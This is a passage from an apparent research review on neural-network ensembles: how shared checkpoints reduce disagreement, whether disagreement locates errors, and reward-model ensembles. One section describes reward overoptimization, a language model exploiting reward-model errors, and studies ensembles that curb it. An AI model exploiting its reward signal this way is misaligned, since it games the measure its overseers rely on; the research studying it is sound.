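share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

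The exponent is close to one half, so the loss grows roughly with the square root of the shared fraction, rising most steeply when that fraction is small. If two models share 12.5% of their training, (0.125)^0.445 is about 0.40, and multiplying by 0.857 gives a 34% loss of spread. Sharing half of the training removes 63% of the spread, and sharing 90% removes about 82%.

The table compares the formula with the measured losses for the five larger sizes.

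| Copied after (bytes per parameter) | Shared training | Loss from the formula | Measured loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% |
| 125 | 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% |

The measured losses come from held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but the formula was fitted to predictions on recent web pages. Refitting it to the FineWeb-Edu results changes the constants only slightly, to 0.846 and 0.467. The figure for 90% is an extrapolation because the latest copies shared only 62.5% of their training.

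The fit excludes the smallest model because its earliest copy had 4% more spread than the independent pair, and a power law for lost spread cannot represent a negative loss. The extra spread is probably due to chance, which can shift the result for a single pair of models by several percentage points, rather than a sign that sharing a little training increases disagreement.

### What the lost spread costs

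At 2.7 million parameters, the parent and its latest copy had the same average loss as the independent pair, 1.5421 bits per byte. Pooling lowered the loss by 0.0303 for the independent pair but only by 0.0075 for the parent and copy. Because the average losses were equal, all of the missing spread became shared error, which left the pooled loss of the parent and copy 0.0228 higher than that of the independent pair.

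Sharing training saves compute, but it saves little if the model is copied early enough to keep most of the disagreement. Two models that share a fraction f of their training save f/2 of the total work. Sharing half therefore saves a quarter of the work and loses 63% of the spread, while sharing 12.5% saves about 6% and loses a third. Larger ensembles save more, since n members that share a fraction f save f(n − 1)/n of the work, or 40% for five members that share half.

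Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest also using late copies to predict the spread of an independent ensemble before training one, by dividing the spread of the late copies by the retained share from the formula. They have not validated this correction, and it is sensitive to errors when the retained share is small. For the latest copies, the correct multiplier was 2.6 at the largest model size and 4.0 at the second smallest. Like any constant correction, even the correct multiplier would adjust only the average level of disagreement.

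### Why the timing matters more than the source of randomness

Early training has such a large effect because small differences grow quickly at that stage. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image network on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing the weights of one copy. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a loss barrier between the finished networks. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training, and the networks kept getting more stable from there.

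Changing the data order disturbs training far more than changing one weight does, so the language models could still separate after 0.5% of training. They had less opportunity to separate the later they started.

In a separate comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that changing both the starting weights and the data order gave only about 4% more spread than changing the starting weights alone. Yet data order alone can produce most of the spread. The earliest copies differed from their parents only in the order of the remaining data, and at the five larger sizes they retained 90% to 95% of the independent spread. The effects of the two sources of randomness overlap, so once either one has separated two runs, the other adds little.

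In image networks too, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that all the sources of randomness they studied had similar effects on how much networks differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that in runs of 64 epochs, varying just one source (starting weights, data order or random changes to the images) produced as much variance as varying all three. But in runs of 4 epochs, varying the starting weights alone gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.45 when all three varied.

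Adding more kinds of randomness to a fine-tune ensemble may help less than one would hope, because all of it starts only after pretraining. Varying data order alone preserved nearly all of the spread when the order began to differ after 1 byte per parameter, but only 25% to 38% when it began to differ after 125 bytes per parameter.

### Can the weights reveal the loss?

Measuring spread requires running both models on a sample of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried an indicator that needs only the weights. List the weights of one model as w₁, w₂, … and those of the other, in the same order, as v₁, v₂, …. With w̄ and v̄ as the averages of the two lists, the Pearson correlation between them is

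Σ(wᵢ − w̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² × Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²)

The correlation is 1 if the weights rise and fall together in exact proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with the finished parent was 0.37 to 0.58, depending on model size, for copies made after 1 byte per parameter, and 0.94 to 0.97 for copies made after 125 bytes per parameter. Spread was lower when copies were made later.

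The correlation does not convert directly into a share of lost spread. The earliest copies had correlations of about 0.5 but lost at most a tenth of their spread. The correlation also depends on which weights are included, because groups of weights with large variance can dominate it. Leaving out the input and output layers and the normalization weights lowered the correlation to between 0.15 and 0.22 for the earliest copies, but it stayed above 0.9 for the latest.

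A low correlation is also weak evidence that two models predict differently, since reordering neurons alone can produce it, but a high correlation is more informative, at least between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

Much of that correlation is inherited from the checkpoint. One can remove this part by subtracting the checkpoint's weights from both models, then compare the directions in which they moved afterward. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (Biggs, Soro and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for language models that shared the first 85% of their training. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for movements in the same direction and 0 for movements at right angles. For copies that continued on the same kind of text, the similarity averaged between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on model size, so they also learned much the same things after they separated.

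Neither indicator has been shown to work for fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the weights of two image networks was closely related to the loss barrier between them, but they found little or no such relationship in fine-tuned language models. They measured barriers rather than spread, so their result doesn't show that weight correlation would fail for fine-tuned models, but it is a reason to check weight correlation against actual predictions before relying on it.

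### Where the formula breaks down

A copy made at the end of training (b = T) is identical to its parent, so it has lost all of the spread, but the formula gives a loss of 85.7%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fails at this point. It must also be wrong for copies made somewhat earlier, but they have no measurements to show where the error begins.

Fine-tuning is near this end. If a developer pretrains a model on a trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on ten million, the shared fraction is 99.999%, and the formula still predicts that about 14% of the spread remains. That remainder comes from the fitted constant and would be the same if the developer fine-tuned on ten tokens, so it isn't a reliable minimum level of disagreement.

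Two more details limit how far the formula applies to late separation. Checks at intermediate training lengths suggested that the loss of disagreement depends on b and T separately, not only on their ratio, so two models that share 90% of a long run might lose a different amount from two that share 90% of a short one. The learning rate also stayed constant until 160 bytes per parameter and then declined until 200. Even the copies that separated last therefore trained for another 35 bytes per parameter at the full rate, whereas developers usually fine-tune a model after its learning rate has declined.

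### Training only small adapters

The part of the experiment closest to fine-tuning is a test of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W is a matrix of pretrained weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

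Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze each parent after training it on 125 bytes of data per parameter, then trained two adapters on the remaining data, each in a different order. Each adapter's matrix A started with random numbers and its matrix B with zeros, so both adapted models initially made the same predictions as the parent. The highest adapter rank was half the model's width.

The resulting pairs had a quarter to half the spread of copies made at the same point with all weights trainable. By the formula, those full copies retain about 30% of the spread of independent runs, so the pairs would retain about 8% to 15%.

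The researchers also compared the adapters directly with independent pairs, which provides a check on this calculation. The table shows how much spread each kind of pair retained, as a percentage of the spread between independent models.

| Parameters (millions) | Full copies | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, highest rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 | 24.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| 6.3 | 28.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| 21 | 30.7 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
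| 50 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| 170 | 38.3 | 10.2 | 17.9 |

The measured range, 9% to 18%, is close to the calculated one. Even at the highest rank, the adapters had less than half the spread of the full copies. Raising the rank increased the spread in the larger models but reduced it in the smallest one shown, so a higher rank does not reliably increase disagreement.

Although the adapters disagreed little, pooling two of them still gave a loss 0.010 to 0.044 bits per byte higher than a single full copy's.

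The low rank may not be the only cause. The adapters used a different training algorithm from the full copies and started it afresh, and the researchers tuned the adapters' learning rate only at the smallest of these five sizes. Better-tuned adapters might separate more.

### From late copies to fine-tuned models

These numbers all come from one research group's recent preprint. Each model size had one parent and one independent model, so the 20 measurements behind the formula are not 20 separate experiments. An unusual parent would distort all four results for its size.

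The models were also very small by current standards, and size seems to matter. Spread between independent models shrinks as models grow, but the spread of the latest copies shrank much more slowly, so the share they retained rose from 25% to 38% across the five larger sizes. If the fitted trends continued to 7 billion parameters, late copies of this kind would retain a little over half. I would not put much weight on that number, because it extrapolates to about 40 times the size of the largest model tested, from one run per size. But the formula might well overstate the loss in large models.

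After copying, the models also continued on the same kind of text as before, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the data. Some of Biggs and colleagues' models continued on a single kind of text, such as code, mathematics or French, after the shared 85% of training. Two copies that continued on the same kind chose different next tokens at 17% to 19% of positions, compared with 37% to 41% for two copies that continued on different kinds. New data can therefore create a lot of disagreement, but mostly when the members receive different data. Members of a fine-tune ensemble normally share their task data, so they are more like the copies that continued on the same kind of text. The study had no fully independent models for comparison, so the share of disagreement that either group retained is unknown.

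Applying these results to task fine-tuning is an inference, because no model in these experiments was trained for a new task or given a new output layer. A short fine-tuning run with small steps should leave less disagreement than the late copies had, though a new random output layer could increase it.

Results from actual fine-tuning are mixed. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers, so more shared training did not always keep the models closer together. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a more recent language model, less stable when they fine-tuned it on math problems. Barriers are an imperfect guide to how much models' predictions differ, but these results are a reason not to extend the formula to fine-tuning without new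 measurements.

In Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, image networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint kept about 72% as much disagreement as networks from separate checkpoints. They measured disagreement by how often the networks chose different labels, which grows roughly in proportion to the gap between predictions. Spread grows roughly with the square of that gap, so the comparable figure for spread is 72% squared, or about 52%. That is far above the 14% that the formula gives when models share nearly all of their training. The language-model results make a large loss of disagreement plausible for fine-tuned language models, but its size has to be measured on the task in question.

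## Does the remaining disagreement show where the model is wrong?

Ensemble members that share a checkpoint disagree less than independent ones, but even a little disagreement is useful if it occurs on the inputs the model gets wrong. Someone deciding which predictions to check, or which examples to label next, needs only a ranking of the inputs, and a uniform loss of disagreement would not change that ranking. Gleave and Irving tested this ranking for reward models in 2022 and found it only weakly related to error. Several other experiments with fine-tuned ensembles look more encouraging, but most measured something easier.

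### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

Gleave and Irving started from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these into reward models on comparisons from earlier research, in which a person chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Each ensemble member had its own randomly initialized output layer and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

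The main experiment used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. About 93,000 comparisons already had labels, but the algorithm could see a label only after choosing that comparison. It repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096. The researchers compared four ways of choosing, using the 417-million-parameter model:

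- Random choice served as the baseline.
- Uncertainty sampling kept the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- Variance sampling kept the comparison on which the members' probabilities differed most.
- Thompson sampling picked one member at random and kept the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

No method did significantly better than random choice over five training seeds. The result was the same with only 1,024 labels, and also when the researchers tested the reward models on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

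Uncertainty sampling probably failed because it selects pairs by total uncertainty, which is high when two summaries are equally good. Variance sampling should have avoided those pairs, so its failure is more surprising.

But active learning can fail even when the uncertainty estimates are good. If all comparisons are about equally informative, no method of choosing among them helps much. The fixed pool may also have limited active learning, because newly written pairs of summaries could have been more informative than any in the pool.

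### A test with known probabilities

To test the disagreement directly, one needs to know how likely people are to prefer each summary, and a single human label doesn't reveal that. Gleave and Irving got around this by training a reward model on all the human comparisons and treating its predictions as the truth. They called this model the oracle. The test had four steps:

1. The oracle gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that people prefer the first summary.
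2. The researchers draw an artificial label at random with that probability.
3. They train an ensemble on some of the comparisons, using the artificial labels.
4. They measure the ensemble's error on each comparison as the KL divergence between its probabilities and the oracle's. This is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart.

An ensemble that predicts 50% for two equally good summaries makes no error in this test, so randomness in the labels no longer distorts the result.

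The researchers ranked the comparisons by error and by the variance among members' probabilities, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the best result for any ensemble. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). Larger models did modestly better. Giving each member different data may have helped slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

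If error and disagreement followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.36, then of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement would also have the larger error about 62% of the time. Checking the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement would find about a quarter of the tenth with the largest errors, compared with 10% for checking a random tenth.

Because the correlation was still rising, Gleave and Irving suggested that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough. That seems doubtful. A variance calculated from 3 members is a noisy estimate of the variance that unlimited members would show, and the noise alone weakens the correlation. Extra members remove the noise, but they don't give the ensemble new reasons to disagree. If noise explains the whole rise, the squared correlation with n members is roughly

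R² / (1 + k/(n − 1))

where R is the correlation with unlimited members and k is a constant. Fitting this to the two measurements gives a k of about 2.4 and an R of about 0.37. The estimate is crude, since it rests on two points and ignores the way the pooled error itself changes with n. But it suggests that 42 members had already reached most of what this kind of ensemble could offer.

The ensemble's pooled probabilities were well calibrated despite the weak correlation. This is possible because calibration describes groups of predictions. Suppose people prefer the first summary 90% of the time in one comparison and 50% in another, and the ensemble predicts 70% for both. It is right on average but off by 20 percentage points on each comparison. If every member predicts 70%, the disagreement is zero and reveals neither error.

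### What the study left open

Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared checkpoint was the cause but did not test this. A test would have required reward models from separate pretraining runs for comparison. Researchers have since made that comparison, described in the section on separate pretraining runs.

Other features of the experiment could explain the weak result. The human labels were noisy, and even reward models trained on the full data set agreed with only 61% to 65% of them. The study covered only one, fairly narrow task. Work from 2017 found that a similar ensemble made learning more efficient in about three-quarters of a set of simulated robot tasks and Atari games. The shared checkpoint could explain why the results differed, but the tasks and networks were also very different.

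The oracle may have made the ensemble look better than it was. It was also a reward model trained on these summaries, so it could have made some of the same mistakes as the ensemble, and the test would have counted those shared mistakes as correct predictions.

### One hundred versions of BERT

Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can disagree a great deal on unfamiliar inputs, as McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples varied between runs.

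On new MNLI pairs, every run had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Each run was wrong on about 16% of pairs, but two runs differed on only 6.9%, so when one run was wrong, another gave the same wrong label between 57% and 78% of the time, depending on how often two runs chose different wrong labels. Comparing two runs would therefore reveal at most 43% of either run's mistakes.

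All 100 runs were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 pairs, about a third of the mistakes an average run makes. Some of these pairs have questionable labels, so the models may have been right. Others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence that reuses its words. In every row of the table below, the second sentence does not follow from the first, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. The examples are new but of the same types as those in HANS.

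| Type of pair | Example | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the baker. / The baker thanked the nurse. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Phrase with a preposition | The nurse near the baker saw the pilot. / The pilot saw the baker. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Clause after "unless" | Unless the baker slept, the nurse left. / The baker slept. | 14 | 70 | 41 |
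| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the baker. / The nurse thanked the baker. | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either-or | The nurse left, or the baker slept. / The baker slept. | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The best and worst runs must give different answers on at least 66% of the swapped pairs. In an ensemble that included both, this disagreement would show that something was wrong, even though most members would usually give the wrong answer. On passives, the average run was right only 1% of the time, so two typical runs can disagree on at most about 2% of the pairs. Without labels, this agreement would make the ensemble look accurate on passives.

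Disagreement thus revealed only some of the weaknesses. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the runs might vary even more if each started from a separately pretrained BERT, but they did not test this.

### Basins that match shortcuts

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* links these differences to the geometry of the loss. The researchers applied the straight-line test to the five of the 100 BERT models that did best on HANS pairs with shared words and the five that did worst. They found barriers only between models from different groups. They also looked for a reordering of neurons that would remove the barriers, but found none.

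They then sorted all the models into two clusters. They measured the distance between two models by the highest barrier on any part of the line between them, which they call the convexity gap. A model's cluster predicted its accuracy on HANS much better than how steeply the loss rose around the model. A similar split appeared among models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, very few models fell outside the main group.

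Neither cluster was better at everything. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Models in the larger one used sentence structure, but were more likely to assume that a sentence implies every complete clause within it. Disagreement in an ensemble with members from both clusters could therefore reveal either shortcut, while members from one cluster would tend to make the same mistake.

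A small ensemble may miss one of the clusters by chance. If 70% of runs ended up in one basin and 30% in the other, all five members of an ensemble would land in the same basin about 17% of the time. A developer could check for this in advance, because the researchers found the clusters using only the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. Longer training might not help. In the experiments with questions, models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted toward the larger one, but those near its center became more settled.

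Large differences between runs don't always show which inputs are difficult. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. With chance effects from the limited test set removed, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. The study attributes the difference to unstable fine-tuning. Unstable runs would disagree often, but partly because some of them are worse at the whole task.

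All of these results come from versions of BERT, which is much smaller than current large models. They show that models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint don't always learn the same strategy, but the number of strategies could be quite different for a large modern model.

### Predicting accuracy for a whole data set

Disagreement can also help estimate how much accuracy will fall under distribution shift. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests a way to do this without labels for the shifted data.

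The method starts from a pattern in the accuracy of several models. If one plots each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie near a straight line. One can make the same plot for agreement, with a point for each pair of models that shows how often they give the same answer on each kind of data. In a sufficiently diverse ensemble, the two plots have nearly the same line:

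Φ⁻¹(shifted) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar) + b

Here, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and applying it makes the relationship closer to linear. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can find a and b from agreement and then use them to predict accuracy.

For example, suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the familiar data and 80% of the shifted data, while another pair agrees on 86% and 72%. Without Φ⁻¹, both points lie on the line shifted = 2 × familiar − 100. A model that is 84% accurate on the familiar data should then be about 68% accurate on the shifted data.

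A shared checkpoint could easily make this method's predictions too optimistic. If all members inherit the same errors, they keep agreeing on the shifted data while their accuracy falls. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned many models from one checkpoint and varied one source of randomness at a time. The table gives the average error of the predicted performance, as a percentage of the actual performance.

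| What varied | Corrupted images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights of the output layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Random tenth of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Random output layers gave the best predictions on every data set. With the other two sources, the models agreed too often on the shifted data.

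The linear model of fine-tuning, in which the order of the data has no lasting effect, helps explain the image results. For those, the researchers trained only an output layer on frozen features from CLIP, a model that connects images with text. In the other columns, they fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, so the features could change too. The choice of randomness mattered less there.

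These results do not contradict those of Gleave and Irving, who also used random output layers, because predicting a model's accuracy on a data set is much easier than identifying its individual errors. Suppose that two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 20 wrong. They share 10 of those mistakes, and each makes another 10 alone. They therefore agree on 80 questions, which matches their accuracy of 80%. But their disagreement is a poor warning about individual answers. It flags only half of the first model's mistakes, and half of the answers it flags are ones that the first model got right.

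The method also depends on the accuracies forming a line, and on some data sets they don't. Neither accuracy nor agreement formed a line on one collection of medical images from different hospitals. When the researchers compared their method with others, they left out data sets where agreement didn't closely follow a line. On the rest, their method usually predicted accuracy better than methods based on a single model's confidence. On language tasks, it also worked across models fine-tuned from different checkpoints, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2.

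### Ensembles that restrain optimization

Using a reward model to improve a language model tests the reward model in a different way. The quality of the language model's responses rises at first but may then fall as the language model exploits errors in the reward model (overoptimization).

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether an ensemble of five reward models could prevent overoptimization. The members started from one checkpoint of Pythia, a family of open language models, and differed only in their output layers and the order of their data. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, replaced human judges. It provided the training labels and measured the true quality of the responses. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

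They combined the members' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented responses, using 0.5 as the multiple.

| Response | Scores from five members | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8, 8, 8, 8, 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
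| C | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose B's score of 6 is correct, but A and C should each score only 3. The average ranks A above B, and the two cautious rules correctly reverse that order. But every rule ranks C first, because all the members overrate it equally.

In one set of experiments, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the reward models picked the best. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules did not. This is good evidence that the members' disagreement contained useful information that their average did not.

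The cautious rules were less effective when Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the responses.

Disagreement can work when a search picks the highest-scoring response out of thousands, even if it ranks ordinary inputs poorly. Such a search favors responses that one reward model scores far too high. Other members are likely to give such a response a much lower score, so even a crude measure of disagreement can catch it. Active learning needs a finer measure, because it has to distinguish between ordinary comparisons on which the members differ only slightly.

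The artificial judge probably also made the task easier, because randomly reversed labels don't push reward models in any consistent direction. People have consistent habits, such as preferring long answers regardless of quality. If the labels reflect that preference, every member can learn it, and the ensemble will resemble the one that overrated response C.

This benefit may not require separate copies of the whole network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares an ensemble of three reward models with a single network that has three output layers. Both led to similar quality, again as measured by a larger reward model. The different output layers may provide most of the useful variety, or the three full copies may have been too alike to add much.

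### More recent reward models

Researchers have tried many other ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models since 2022. *RewardUQ* (2026) cites three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which uncertainty estimates reduced the number of labels needed to train a reward model, so the negative result of Gleave and Irving does not hold everywhere. But most studies test a single method and look only at the final result, so it is hard to tell how good the uncertainty estimates were.

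*RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same data:

- An ensemble of 20 small output networks on top of one frozen language model.
- An ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own output layer.
- One model that uses dropout to make 20 different predictions.
- One linear output layer with a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty, much like the one in the linear model of fine-tuning.

The researchers started from versions of Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Qwen 3 is a family of language models from 2025. They also used versions that others had fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They tested the LoRA and dropout methods only up to 4 billion parameters because of the cost.

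Adding the same number to all of a model's rewards doesn't change which response it ranks higher, so members of either ensemble could give different rewards while ranking responses the same way. The researchers prevented this by penalizing rewards far from zero. Gleave and Irving avoided the problem by comparing probabilities, in which such shifts cancel out. A further penalty kept each member's weights near their own random starting point, which preserves differences that ordinary weight decay would remove.

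No method was best in every setting. The starting checkpoint and its size mattered most. The methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it was already a reward model, and the researchers argue that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with one. However, the members of an ensemble would still share this better checkpoint, so their remaining errors may be no easier to detect.

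Larger models also brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They counted a prediction as confident if the ranges of plausible rewards for the two responses did not overlap. As models grew, the share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident wrong ones fell.

The ranking of methods depends on a score that combines accuracy with confidence. If a model makes T correct predictions and F wrong ones, and is confident in C_T of the correct ones and C_F of the wrong ones, its score is

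C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

Ignoring a model's uncertainty can raise this score. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right. If it is confident in 40 of the correct predictions and only 5 of the wrong ones, its confidence is informative and it scores 0.34. If it is confident in all 100, it scores 0.40, even though its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. The researchers required reasonable calibration when they chose the training settings, but a well-calibrated model that reports no uncertainty about its rewards could still pass. The separate rates of confidence among correct and wrong predictions are therefore more useful for finding errors than the combined ranking.

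## Can one larger model match an ensemble on unfamiliar data?

Training and running five models costs about five times as much as one, and a developer could spend the same money on a single larger model. If that model were as accurate as the ensemble on unfamiliar data, and as good at flagging its likely errors, there would be little reason to build the ensemble. Abe and colleagues argue that a larger model can match an ensemble on both. Their evidence is strong for accuracy, at least for image classifiers, but weaker for flagging likely errors.

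### Disagreement on familiar and shifted images

Abe and colleagues trained ten kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five copies of each, using the standard recipe for a deep ensemble. They tested the networks on ordinary test images and on three kinds of shifted data:

- New photographs that other researchers had collected by the original procedures, on which networks tend to do worse.
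- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet.
- Test images with artificial blur, fog and other corruptions.

The members disagreed more on the shifted images than on familiar ones, but each member was also less certain by itself. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the average member was equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same on both. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. This counts against the common explanation that ensembles are more cautious on unfamiliar data because nothing makes their members agree outside the training images they have all fitted.

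An invented example shows how both findings can be true:

| Images | Disagreement | Share of familiar images | Share of shifted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members confident on average | 0.02 | 90% | 60% |
| Members unsure on average | 0.20 | 10% | 40% |

Average disagreement more than doubles, from 0.038 on the familiar images to 0.092 on the shifted ones, although within each row it is the same for both kinds of image. All of the increase comes from the shifted set having more images for which the members' predictions are uncertain, and a single network could have detected that.

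Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, has higher variance on unfamiliar data even when the noise is equal. They therefore advise caution about treating an ensemble's disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and its members' average uncertainty as aleatoric.

However, their test compared familiar images with shifted ones rather than correct predictions with wrong ones. Disagreement still varies among images on which the members are equally unsure. That variation could help find mistakes even if it doesn't show which data set an image came from.

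### Which images improve

The next experiment measured the Brier score on individual images. This score is the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the true label (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). As with other squared losses, pooling the members' predictions gives a score on every image that is lower than the members' average score by exactly their disagreement.

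Abe and colleagues tested whether a larger network and an ensemble improve predictions on the same images. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, a similar network with wider layers. The two had nearly equal Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected photographs of the same classes. For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs. They found a similar pattern with an ensemble of VGG-11s, an older type of network.

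Some correlation is inevitable, because any better model has plenty of room to improve on an image that the ResNet-18 gets badly wrong. But the improvements from ensembling and widening were about as similar as those of two ensembles, or two single models, with matched performance. Ensembling and widening therefore seem to help with much the same images. The researchers conclude that disagreement is an estimate of how much a larger network would improve the prediction for a given image.

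That conclusion is plausible, but an ensemble also lets a user see where its members disagree before the data is labeled. The wide network outputs only class probabilities, which don't indicate how much it improved on the smaller network. To find out, a user would have to run the smaller network too and compare their predictions, which is already a kind of ensemble.

### Accuracy on shifted data

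Models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data often lie near a straight line, as the previous section described. Abe and colleagues drew this line for 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, then compared ensembles with it. If disagreement among members gave extra protection against distribution shift, the ensembles would be more accurate on shifted data than the line predicts.

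The ensembles did better than their own members on shifted images, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on familiar images predicted. Lines relating the two accuracies, fitted separately to single networks and to ensembles, had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. The ensembles also showed no additional advantage in Brier score, log loss or a measure of calibration.

More varied ensembles did no better. The researchers grouped networks of different architectures by accuracy and combined four at random from each group. These mixed ensembles followed the same pattern, as did methods that approximate an ensemble with less compute, such as making several predictions with dropout.

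Abe and colleagues do not advise against ensembles, which may still be the more convenient way to improve accuracy because training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. They limit their claims to large neural networks that can fit their training data almost perfectly, not methods such as random forests.

### What equal scores leave open

The members of these ensembles did not share a pretrained checkpoint, so shared pretraining can't explain the ensembles' lack of extra robustness. Members fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually disagree less, so a larger pretrained model might compete with that kind of ensemble even more easily, but the researchers did not make that comparison.

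A single model that matches an ensemble's accuracy and calibration may also differ from it in the confidence it reports on each input. For example, two perfectly calibrated classifiers could each label 80 of 100 images correctly, with the first reporting 80% confidence on every image and the second reporting 95% on 75 images and 35% on the other 25. Checking any 25 images would find about 5 of the first classifier's 20 mistakes, while checking the 25 low-confidence images would find about 16 of the second's.

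The Brier score would distinguish these two classifiers, and Abe and colleagues matched their models on it. But the score is an average, so two models with equal Brier scores can be unsure about different images. A single model may also give the same probabilities for a blurred photograph of a familiar object as for a sharp photograph of something it has never seen.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the warnings more directly in language models. They estimated how far a model's next-token probabilities were from the true ones in each context, using a much stronger model's predictions in place of the unknown true probabilities. They then tried to predict this error from either the entropy of one model or the spread of an ensemble of two or three separately trained models.

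The table shows the share of the variation in error that each measure explained at the largest size tested in each family. DataDecide and Delphi are open model families with several training seeds per size. The Qwen ensembles pair models from two generations, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

| Family | Spread of the ensemble | Entropy of one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 |
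| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 |

A simple predictor trained on one model's internal features did worse than both, but it had only about 1,500 training examples. In the researchers' own small models, by contrast, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

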